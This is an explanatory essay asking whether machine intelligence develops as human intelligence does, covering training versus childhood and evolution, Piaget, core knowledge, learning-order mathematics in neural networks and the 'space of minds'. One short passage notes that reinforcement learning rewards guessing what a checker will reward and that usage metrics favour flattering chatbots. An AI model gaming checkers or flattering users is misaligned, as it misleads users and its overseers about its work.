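# Does machine intelligence develop the way human intelligence does?

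## What is being compared: childhood, evolution and the training of machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. For most of its history since the 1950s, it has produced narrow AI: systems competent only at the tasks for which someone built or trained them. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster cannot read a menu. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, and would apply what it learned in one field to another without a programmer having to start again. Definitions of AGI set different thresholds. On a scale that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, while a superhuman one outperforms all of them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such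 as ChatGPT, are hard to classify as either narrow AI or AGI. They translate, write programs and prove theorems, which used to require separate systems, but researchers still disagree about whether any of them is general.

Humans are born able to do very little and acquire many abilities in a fairly regular order. Children see objects, move about, talk and guess at other people's thoughts years before they learn algebra or law. People have long asked whether machines develop in a similar order, and those who disagree are often comparing different things.

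### How a current model comes to be

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. Engineers choose the network's layout and start with random weights, so the untrained model produces gibberish.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 2 bits, and one in a thousand gives about 10. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, adjusts all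 the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to more text. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (2017) expresses the aim of such learning as minimizing J\*(θ) = E[ℓ(z, θ)], where θ stands for all the weights, z for one piece of data and ℓ for the loss on it. J\* is the average loss over everything the learner might ever meet. No learner meets everything, so the program lowers the average over a finite sample, and the engineers hope that the loss on other data falls too. The network learns whatever grammar and geography it has because they help it predict text, not because anyone wrote them in.

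Developers then usually train the model on worked examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a checker marks the final answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to a year-end account on hsu.cy (2025), laboratories spent 2025 on models of about the same size as before but ran reinforcement learning for much longer.

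Once people are using a model, its weights stay fixed except when developers update it. A conversation affects the model's output because the earlier text is part of the input, and some products keep notes between conversations, but the next user still gets the same network. A child's brain, in contrast, keeps changing with experience. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want machines to keep learning too. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they describe a company that aims to build agents that continue to learn from their own experience.

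### Several processes with one name

Human "development" can mean childhood, evolution or cultural history. In childhood, one brain changes over some twenty years through growth and experience. Evolution alters the genes of whole populations over hundreds of millions of years. Cultural history covers the few thousand years in which people worked out writing, numerals and courts of law, and then taught them. Place-value arithmetic, for example, took civilisations millennia to work out, but a child can learn it from a decent teacher in a couple of years.

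Applied to machines, "development" can mean a single training run, which lasts weeks or months and changes the weights of one network. Researchers can follow a run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through, and testing each one. "Development" can also mean the succession of models over the decades, from checkers programs to image classifiers to chatbots. A new model commonly starts again from random weights and benefits from its predecessors through the engineers' code, know-how and collections of data. The statement that AI mastered chess before vision describes this succession, since no single network learned the two in that order, and the order partly reflects what engineers chose to work on.

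The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and learning. In animals, evolution is an outer loop that acts across generations, and learning is an inner loop that acts within one life. A network that starts from random weights must get from its data both what an animal inherits and what an animal learns. Zador suggests, only half seriously, that engineers might as well rename supervised learning "supervised evolution".

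Writers can easily lose track of whether they are comparing training to childhood or to evolution. Suppose a columnist writes that machines are very poor learners, because a language model needs trillions of words to learn what a three-year-old learns from a few tens of millions. The columnist then adds that machines develop extremely fast, because training took three months and evolution took half a billion years to get from fish to humans. Each claim has a defensible reading, but the first compares training to childhood and the second compares it to evolution. Together they imply that the machine learns both far more slowly and far faster than people do, so the columnist can pick whichever claim suits the conclusion.

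The columnist can fix the argument by choosing one comparison and keeping to it. If the training run stands for childhood, the fish are irrelevant, and the machine's months should be compared with the child's years. The columnist must then admit that the child began with inherited wiring and the network with random numbers, so the gap in words is not purely a gap in learning skill. If the run stands for evolution and childhood together, the fish are relevant, but everything the child's ancestors lived through also counts as data, so the human total is more than a few tens of millions of words.

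Even the match between pretraining and evolution is loose. Zador points out that evolution can pass on only a little information. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, which hold at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, and specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome is about a million times too small for that, so it must contain rules for wiring a brain, whereas pretraining produces an explicit value for every weight. In a November 2025 report by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that whatever evolution did to prepare infants for learning had very little to do with language, whereas language models learn mainly from text, which was produced by mature minds. Pretraining therefore draws heavily on cultural history, which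 was available to neither evolution nor a toddler.

### Four ways for two learners to be alike

Even when the processes are kept separate, "does it develop the same way?" is too coarse a question. Two learners can be alike or differ in order (which abilities come first), rate (how much experience each ability takes), mechanism (what process produces the ability) and end state (what kind of mind results).

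Two imaginary pupils, Ana and Bo, are learning to add. Ana counts on her fingers, then learns to write numbers in columns and carry, which takes her about three hundred exercises. Bo, who has an extraordinary memory, memorizes solved sums from a book that gives equal space to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit sums. There are 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, 8,100 of two two-digit numbers and 810,000 of two three-digit numbers. Both pupils pass the one-digit test first, then the two-digit, then the three-digit. Ana follows this order because each step builds on the one before, while Bo follows it because he finishes the shorter lists sooner.

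Ana and Bo pass the tests in the same order, so a parent who saw only that order would say they were developing alike. But their rates differ by a factor of well over two thousand, and their mechanisms have nothing in common. Whether they reach the same end state depends on where the testing stops. Their results are indistinguishable up to three digits, but on a four-digit sum Ana slowly gets the answer and Bo can't give one.

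Arguments about AI often shift from one of these respects to another. Zador does this openly and gives a reason. He thinks "artificial general intelligence" is a misleading name, because people use it to mean a very particular set of human abilities. He then argues from end state to mechanism, inferring that only a machine built rather like a brain could have all of them. The example of Bo shows that this inference needs support, and progress since 2019 has weakened it. Zador then placed neural networks below a four-year-old in language and reasoning, but networks with little resemblance to a brain have since improved greatly in both. The full set of human abilities may still require something brainlike, but nobody can now assume that it does.

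### What psychologists found in childhood

The best-known account of the order in which human abilities develop comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who first questioned schoolchildren and later studied infancy by watching his own three children. He described four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants know the world through looking, grasping and sucking, and only gradually come to understand that a hidden object still exists. In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, children use words and play at pretending, but a child who sees water poured from a wide glass into a tall one will typically insist that there is now more of it. In the concrete operational stage, from about seven to eleven, they grasp quantity, ordering and classes, but only when reasoning about concrete things. In the formal operational stage, from about eleven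 or twelve, they can reason about the abstract and the hypothetical, as algebra requires. Piaget allowed the ages to vary but held that the sequence was fixed, because each stage reorganised what the previous one had built. His theory therefore covers both the order of development and its mechanism. Later research has challenged the sharp boundaries between stages, since the same child may reason at different levels on different tasks, and many adults reason formally only some of the time.

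Many of Piaget's successors think he also underrated infants, because he judged what they knew by what they did with their hands. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman instead measured how long five-month-olds looked at an event. The infants first got used to a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge. The experimenters then stood a box behind it. On some trials the screen stopped where the box should have stopped it, and on others it swung on through the space that the box had occupied. The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, as if they expected the hidden box to be still there. Piaget's infants did not search for a hidden toy until they were months older. Psychologists call this design a violation-of-expectation test, and they have since given versions of it to trained AI models. Spelke and others used results like these to develop the idea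 of core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, agents, number and space that infants show very early and may partly inherit. On this account infants expect an object to hold together and to move along an unbroken path, and they expect people to act towards goals. Sceptics reply that the impossible swing was also the familiar one, and that the infants may have looked longer because they had not finished looking at it.

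It is still disputed how much infants inherit and how much they learn within a few months. Zador's examples suggest a mixture. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces when they first meet them, but monkeys and people clearly need experience to recognise particular faces. Either way, the infant does not start from anything like random weights. The MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, quoted in the report by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, says people are "intelligent from the start", at simple things and then at harder ones, while an AI system can start out very dumb and become very smart. He sees this as a flaw to fix. Whether or not it is a flaw, any comparison of how fast people and machines develop has to allow for this difference in starting point.

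### The data gap

People and machines differ most visibly in the rate at which they take in language. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, and at most roughly 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Developers routinely train even openly available models on trillions of words. One trillion words is 25,000 times the upper limit for a three-year-old, and a child hearing a million words a month would need about 83,000 years to hear them. The ratio matters more because, Frank finds, children get more out of each additional word as they grow, and language models do not.

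The gap in word counts is beyond dispute, but it is only a rough measure of how efficiently each learner learns, because words are only part of what a child takes in. Zador notes that the total sensory input of a child's first months is very large, even though almost none of it comes with labels. To get as many labelled pictures as one image-answering system used in training, more than ten million, a child would have to ask a question every second for months. A toddler also hears "cup" while holding a cup, and infants choose what to look at and when to stop looking, as the developmental psychologist Laura Schulz stresses in the MIT report. Children also have inherited wiring, so the 25,000 to 1 ratio compares learners that differ in both what they start with and what they learn from. It would be surprising if these differences explained the whole gap, but nobody can tell from the ratio alone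 how much of it is due to machines having a worse way of learning.

### Moravec's paradox

Children learn to see and walk before they play board games. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers had done nearly the reverse. They could play checkers at an adult level, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained very hard or impossible. This observation and his evolutionary explanation for it are now called Moravec's paradox. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and has made people so good at both that they feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still clumsy at it. How hard a skill feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to build, and a skill that comes early and easily to a child may come late to a machine.

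The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), replies that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, which researchers do not work on. Countless tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines and interest nobody. Others, such as predicting stock prices, are too hard for both, so serious researchers mostly avoid them. With those two groups left out, the remaining tasks are bound to suggest that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a favourite illustration of the paradox until it improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book and had lacked only the hardware. These are good reasons not to forecast with the paradox, but the narrower historical point still holds. Programs played respectable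 checkers decades before any could reliably tell a coffee cup from a chair, and no child learns to do these things in that order.

### Machines meant to grow up

Some researchers have wanted to design machines to develop as humans do from the beginning. Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the imitation game (a conversation test now called the Turing test), estimated that a program able to play the game well might need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so might be easy to program.

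Turing treated the child machine's education as separate from its evolution, in which he likened the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Research on core knowledge suggests that the child's brain is far from the mostly blank notebook he supposed. Language models also train on far more words than a child encounters, so by that measure at least, he was far off in assuming, as a first approximation, that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

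Turing was undecided about where the education should begin. One could start with something abstract like chess, or give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought both should be tried. AI researchers put much of their early effort into board games and logic. Developmental robotics, which emerged around the end of the century and held its first international workshop at Michigan State University in April 2000, took the other approach. Its researchers want robots to build up skills cumulatively, as infants do, by exploring and by dealing with people. For instance, they give a robot something like curiosity by rewarding it internally for novelty or for making progress at learning. Some also imitate maturation by gradually letting a robot use more of its joints or see in finer detail.

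The most famous attempt was Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1993. They hypothesized that human-level intelligence requires experience of interacting with people, as infants get, and that people would more readily provide it to a machine with a humanlike body. The team built a trunk, a head and arms, with video cameras for eyes, but legs remained a goal. Marvin Minsky, another of the founders of AI, thought the project should have been a software simulation. Development had stopped by 2003, and Cog is now in MIT's museum. The project's end is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Cog never got anything like an infant's years of practice and its builders had much weaker learning methods than those available now.

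The child machine still has advocates. Sutton uses Turing's idea to criticize how laboratories now build language models, according to an essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that MarketNews reposted. A child machine would learn by interacting with the world, without a giant stage of imitating web pages and without supervised fine-tuning, which Sutton says has no counterpart among animals. Turing was less strict about how the machine should learn. He calculated that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than their total number allows, so he also wanted the teacher to be able to tell the machine what to do in a symbolic language.

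## Why different learners could acquire abilities in the same order

A language model has no body, parents or childhood, but its abilities could still arrive in roughly the same order as a child's. The main reason to expect this is that the order may come from the subject matter rather than the learner. Some regularities in the world are so widespread that many kinds of learner would pick them up early, and some skills are parts of other skills, so they have to be learned first. Similarly, a newcomer to a city gets to know the main roads before the alleys, whether she walks or cycles, because more of her journeys use the main roads. If an alley can only be reached from a particular road, she also has to find that road first.

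### A network simple enough to solve

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, learn widespread regularities first. "Linear" means that each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total. Units in practical networks also apply a nonlinear function to the total, such as one that turns negative values into zero. "Deep" means that the network has at least one hidden layer between input and output. With one hidden layer, an input x produces the output W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are tables of weights (the raised numbers are labels, not powers). A single table equal to their product would produce the same output, so the hidden layer changes how the network learns without letting it compute anything new.

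The input identifies a thing, and the network has to output that thing's properties. Suppose the things are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, the oak and the rose have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark, petals). After each example, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

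Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table of things and properties into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the things to a pattern across the properties, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. In this example, one mode covers what all four things have in common, one separates animals from plants, one the canary from the salmon, and one the oak from the rose. Their strengths are in the ratio 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because it carries information about all four things instead of two.

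Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in their *Supplementary Information*, show that if the weights start out small and random, the modes barely interfere with one another, so one can follow each of them separately. Let a be the strength that the network has so far given to a mode. It starts near zero and should end at s. The signal passes through two layers, so a is the product of c, the mode's strength from input to hidden layer, and d, its strength from hidden layer to output. Training changes them according to

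τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

The bracket is the amount still to learn. The factor in front of it is there because a change in one layer affects the output only as far as the other layer passes it on. Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is a time constant, which is shorter when there are more examples or when each adjustment is larger. From a small start c and d stay roughly equal, and the rule for differentiating a product then gives

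τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes an infection spreading through a fixed population. Growth is slow while a is tiny, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

The curve is S-shaped, starting at a₀ when t = 0 and approaching s for large t. The network has half learned the mode (a = s/2) at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1).

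Suppose three modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1 all start at 0.01. They reach half their final strength at about 0.75τ, 1.32τ and 2.30τ. When the strongest is half learned, the middle one has reached 9 percent of its final strength and the weakest only 4 percent. Early growth is exponential at a rate of 2s/τ, where s is the mode's strength, so modest differences in strength compound. Smaller starting values make learning look more like a series of stages. If the weakest mode started at 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it would take 5.8τ rather than 1.2τ to reach a tenth of its final strength, but the climb from one tenth to nine tenths would still take 2.2τ.

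Without the hidden layer, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the strength learned so far. Stronger modes grow faster but have proportionally further to go, so all three reach half strength at the same time, about 0.69τ. So even in this very simple setting, the order depends on the learner having at least two layers of weights as well as on the data. Saxe and colleagues found that adding more layers makes little further difference.

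### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe and colleagues showed that the same ordering holds beyond the four-item example. They analysed data generated by a branching tree, in which each property passes from the root to the twigs with a small chance of flipping along every branch, so items on neighbouring twigs share most of their properties. They proved that broader distinctions always have stronger modes in such data. Knowing that something is an animal helps to predict many properties of many items, while knowing that it is a canary rather than a robin corrects only a few properties of two items. A deep linear network that starts from small weights must therefore separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish, and then robins from canaries.

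Developmental psychologists have long reported that infants and children also tend to draw broad distinctions before fine ones. The network also makes a childlike kind of mistake. Children sometimes hold beliefs that they can't have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones. The network makes a similar mistake when it predicts whether a salmon can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Once it has learned the mode that all four things share, its prediction is 1/4, because one of the four flies. After it learns to tell animals from plants, the prediction rises to 1/2, because one of the two animals flies. The prediction falls to 0 only when the network learns to tell the canary from the salmon. On this question the network gets worse before it gets better, though its total error never rises. A network without a hidden layer never does this. Shared mistakes are stronger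 evidence of likeness than a shared order, because fewer processes would produce them. But the match is only qualitative, because the researchers compared the network with general findings about children and did not fit it to any particular child's answers.

Toddlers say "bird" well before they say "animal" or "robin", which seems to contradict the idea that children learn broad categories before fine ones. Psychologists call the middle level, which includes "bird", the basic level. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming comes later than the preverbal sorting in which infants go from broad to fine, and that people may use some names more often. This doesn't explain laboratory experiments with invented categories, in which people often learn the middle level first even though the experimenters tightly control how often each category appears. For these results, Saxe and colleagues propose that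 if things in different middle-level categories are sufficiently unlike one another, the middle-level modes become the strongest and the network learns them first.

The theory can therefore accommodate the basic level, but it loses some predictive power. It predicts only that strong modes come before weak ones, and researchers have to measure the data to find out which modes are strong. That is easy for four items and seven properties, but very hard for everything a child sees and hears in two years.

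### Skills that contain other skills

The argument from prerequisites doesn't require measuring the data. Long division includes subtraction, so anyone who does long division by the usual method must already be able to subtract. Piaget used similar reasoning to argue for a fixed sequence of stages.

Induction heads in language models are a clear example. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens in the text. Suppose a text contains an unusual surname after "Professor", and "Professor" then appears again. To predict the surname, one head first has to label each position with the token that came before it. A second head, the induction head, can then find the position labelled "Professor" and copy the token there. The second head is useless without the first. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the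 labelling heads develop first. It also describes a study of 34 models in which all those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads formed.

Prerequisites can also affect how long learning takes. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* introduces a measure called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a learner must combine in one step. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term adds one input to those before it, so the leap is 1. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, using only one or two of the inputs doesn't reduce the learner's error, so the leap is 3. The paper conjectures that learning time grows roughly as d raised to the leap or to 2, whichever is larger, where d is the total number of inputs. It proves this for certain two-layer networks under technical conditions. With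 100 inputs, the first target would take about ten thousand steps and the second about a million. A learner of this kind therefore learns complex skills much sooner when learning the simpler parts also reduces its error.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that one skill contains another, because this is often true only of the way people do it. A child must be able to see the pieces before she can play chess on a board, but a chess program receives the position as symbols and doesn't need to see them. Bo, the pupil who memorised his sums, passed tests of three-digit addition without learning to carry. Learners like these have found a shortcut, a way to succeed at the harder task without the simpler skills it usually requires.

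Neural networks readily take shortcuts. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to give the right answer. Scrambling the photographs left the trained networks' performance perfect, while scrambling the digits reduced it to chance, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs. Someone who assumed that high scores required recognising the photographs would have credited the networks with an ability they lacked.

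In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how often prerequisites come first in real language models. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They ran both sets on saved checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of the parts, and in 3 before both.

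This supports the argument as a strong tendency, but not as a law. Ties count as successes, and because the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, two skills learned at quite different times can appear tied. The exceptions need not violate logic, because Liu and colleagues defined prerequisites by how they built the tasks and made no claim about what happens inside the models. For example, a task that asked for the first letter of the "-ing" form of "run" would seem to require making the form, but a model could answer without making it because "run" and "running" begin with the same letter.

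### From linear networks to language models

Practical networks are not linear, so it matters whether the strong-before-weak order also holds in them. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a single explanation for why several kinds of network learn in stages. A saddle is a setting of the weights at which the loss is flat but not at its lowest, like the top of a mountain pass. Training almost stalls near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues show that the best solutions available to a small network reappear as saddles in a larger one. The larger network can therefore start out behaving like a network with one working unit, stall, then behave like one with two, and so on. A unit may be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, depending on the network's design.

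"Simple" here means that a few units are enough, and nobody has shown that this generally matches what is simple for a child. The same network may also learn smoothly instead of in stages if its weights start out larger, and different data or a different network design can also remove the plateaus.

The mathematics has become firmer since then, mostly for small networks. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the randomness of training on a few examples at a time does not fundamentally change the sequence. For a class of nonlinear two-layer networks, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives the same ordering rule that Saxe and colleagues found, in which the network first learns the directions most correlated with the target. Deeper networks are harder to study. Bantzis,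 Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analyse how such a network leaves its first saddle, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering the whole of training as an open problem. No theorem of this kind yet establishes the order in which a large language model will acquire its abilities.

Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by when each language model first exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Across 45 pairs of models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then tasks such as translation that need knowledge, and then harder or composite tasks. The agreement fell substantially when they instead counted a skill as acquired once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suspect this measure counts skills that weak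 models never properly acquire, but the drop shows that how closely the orders match depends partly on what counts as having an ability.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared a wider range of learners in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using three quite different network designs, two collections of text, and models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. In every case, the models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer and longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task itself may lead models to rely on such patterns, since a word that often follows a certain phrase is likely to follow it again. The results are good evidence that the order doesn't depend on one particular network design, but much weaker evidence about children, because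 all of these models learned by predicting the next token of English text.

### Changing the learner, or what it learns from

Changing the learning rule alone can reverse the order. Most of the work so far assumes ordinary gradient descent, the basic way of adjusting weights to lower the loss. Muon, a newer method that developers have used for large models including DeepSeek-V4, evens out the adjustments so that strong and weak modes grow at the same speed. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, building on earlier theory. In a two-layer linear network, this version finishes learning the weak modes first because they have less far to grow, and each mode takes time proportional to the square root of its strength. The table applies the three rules to the modes from the earlier example.

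| Strength of mode | Gradient descent, two layers: time to half strength | Gradient descent, one layer: time to half strength | Spectral gradient descent, two layers: time relative to the weakest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75τ | 0.69τ | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.32τ | 0.69τ | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.30τ | 0.68τ | 1.0 |

The learning rule also affected what the networks learned. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks to map inputs from seven sources to outputs in seven formats, but showed them only some of the pairings. Both networks learned their training examples perfectly, but the one trained with ordinary gradient descent found the structure common to all the pairings and could handle new ones, while the one trained with the spectral method memorised the pairings in its training data. The order in which a learner acquires things can therefore affect whether it ends up more like Ana or more like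 Bo.

These results rule out the strongest case for similarity, that the world forces every possible learner through the same steps. They don't rule out a weaker claim, that learners with certain features in common tend to follow the same order when they learn from similar data. It is not obvious that children and language models share those features or learn from similar data. Nobody has established that brains learn by anything like gradient descent, and the *tabula rasa* solution, as Saxe and colleagues call it, explicitly excludes learners that start with substantial knowledge. If infants are born with some grasp of objects and agents, as research on core knowledge suggests, the solution does not describe how they begin.

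Their data differ too. Imagine one mode for whether an object has support beneath it and another for whether a word belongs to legal or everyday language. To use invented numbers, their strengths might be 4 and 1 in an infant's experience, because infants often see things fall and rarely hear legal language, and 1 and 4 in a large collection of text. The same equation then gives opposite orders. The infant learns about support at 0.75τ and the word distinction at 2.30τ, while the text learner learns the word distinction first. The difference is probably smaller for language, because what children hear has some of the same structure as text. Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, trained networks to predict words in 5 million words of speech to children under three, and found that the networks came to represent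 abstract categories of grammar and meaning.

Even where the order matches, we can infer little from the theory about other ways in which two learners are alike. Each learner has its own τ, so one can be thousands of times slower than another and still learn everything in the same sequence. The data gap therefore neither supports nor undermines the theory. A shared order also doesn't show that the learners share a mechanism. Psychologists have non-neural accounts of how children discover categories, including ones based on Bayesian inference, and even a learner that only kept tallies would have more evidence for broad distinctions than for fine ones. Some researchers argue that large networks converge on shared representations of the world, but that is a separate claim about the end state, and passing through the same early steps would not establish it. Saxe and colleagues say that their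 network captures very little of what people know about meaning. They list understanding other minds and working out causes among the things it cannot capture, and these are some of the abilities whose order in childhood psychologists have studied most closely.

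## Why machine minds could differ in kind from human ones

Even if a machine and a child learned the same things in the same order, they could end up with very different minds. In 1984, the British philosopher Aaron Sloman gave researchers a way to picture how different in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the minds that evolved on Earth, any that exist elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and all the artificial ones people might build. According to Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman thought the space had many discontinuities, so it was neither a continuum nor a simple division between things with and without minds.

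The discontinuities matter because minds on either side of one differ in kind, not just in degree. People who forget names often differ only in degree from people who seldom do. A patient with severe damage to both hippocampi differs from them in kind, because he can hold a conversation today but will remember almost none of it tomorrow, and practising names won't help him. Researchers have given several reasons for expecting machines to differ from people in kind. Some apply only to how laboratories build language models now, while others apply to almost any machine.

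### What shaped each kind of mind

Karpathy argues that animals and language models differ mainly because different pressures shaped them. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he writes that laboratories are "summoning ghosts", meaning imperfect replicas of people, distilled from documents that people have written. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), he writes that animals had to stay alive in a dangerous physical world and to compete and cooperate with one another. They therefore have fear, anger and disgust as ready-made rules for survival, and social animals devote much of their brains to working out what others are up to.

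Language models face different pressures from animals. Pretraining favours whatever helps to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning favours guessing what a task's checker will reward. Companies also compare versions of a chatbot by how many people use it each day, which favours flattery. Karpathy says the hardware and learning rules differ too, but he thinks the pressures matter most, because they determine what each kind of system becomes in the long run. He also expects these pressures to make models' abilities more uneven than animals', because an animal may die if it fails at any of its many tasks, while a model can miscount the letters in "strawberry" with little consequence.

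Selection plausibly shapes minds, but it is hard to infer a particular mind from a particular pressure. Natural selection has produced both squid and squirrels. It also leaves weaknesses in place when they rarely affect survival, such as most people's poor mental arithmetic. Different pressures can lead to similar results when a problem has few good solutions. Karpathy suggests that language models, which he calls ghosts, may turn out to be to animals what planes are to birds. Planes and birds came about in completely different ways, but both have wings because both have to fly through air.

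The best reply to Karpathy is that learning to predict human text pushes a model towards human ways of thinking. If a model has to predict what the younger of two quarrelling sisters in a novel says next, it will do better if it represents her as jealous. Over trillions of words, training favours the concepts that people use to understand one another. Karpathy accepts much of this, and says that models remain rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from what people have written.

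Having the concept of a motive doesn't require having the motive. A historian can understand exactly why a medieval knight feared dishonour without fearing it herself. A model could likewise represent fear accurately without containing anything that functions as fear does in an animal. Training on human text therefore gives us good reason to expect models to share our concepts, but much less reason to expect them to share our drives.

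The pressures from text, checkers and daily users are specific to today's language models. Karpathy's broader argument applies to any machine selected by developers and customers rather than by survival and reproduction. He doesn't expect anyone to rerun evolution, so on his view the difference is likely to last.

### Learning from observation and from action

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current models learn differently from children, whatever the models end up knowing. They divide learning into two kinds.

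System A learns from observation by hiding part of a piece of data and adjusting itself to predict the hidden part from the rest. Pretraining a language model is an example. Infants appear to do something similar with faces. At six months they can tell individual monkeys apart as well as individual people, but by nine months, after seeing mostly people, they are better at telling people apart.

System B learns from action. It tries things and adjusts its policy, π, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to maximise

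J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at step t, the sum runs over all the steps, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. Children learn to walk largely this way. They roll, crawl and wobble, and at first don't try to copy how adults move.

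Each system can help with the other's weaknesses. System A has no way to choose what data to get next, and it is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B needs an enormous number of attempts to learn, especially in a body with two or three hundred ways of moving. If System A can predict what an action will do, System B needs to try fewer actions. System B's actions can in turn produce data for System A, as when shaking a closed box makes a sound that helps identify what is inside.

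A mind needs a way to decide when to watch, when to act and what to learn from, which Dupoux and colleagues call System M, for meta-control. Other parts process sights and move muscles, and System M connects or disconnects them in response to simple signals, such as uncertainty, surprise, pain or the sight of someone's direct gaze. Infants, for example, look most at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated, and children may ask for help when they notice that they don't understand. During sleep, the brain shuts out most of the senses and blocks movement while it replays memories.

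Dupoux and colleagues argue that engineers do the work of System M for language models. The engineers choose the data, schedule a long phase of System A and then a phase of System B, and watch the results to see what needs changing. As a result, the model can't decide whom to believe. A child learns more readily from people who have proved reliable, whereas data teams do most of a model's filtering before training begins.

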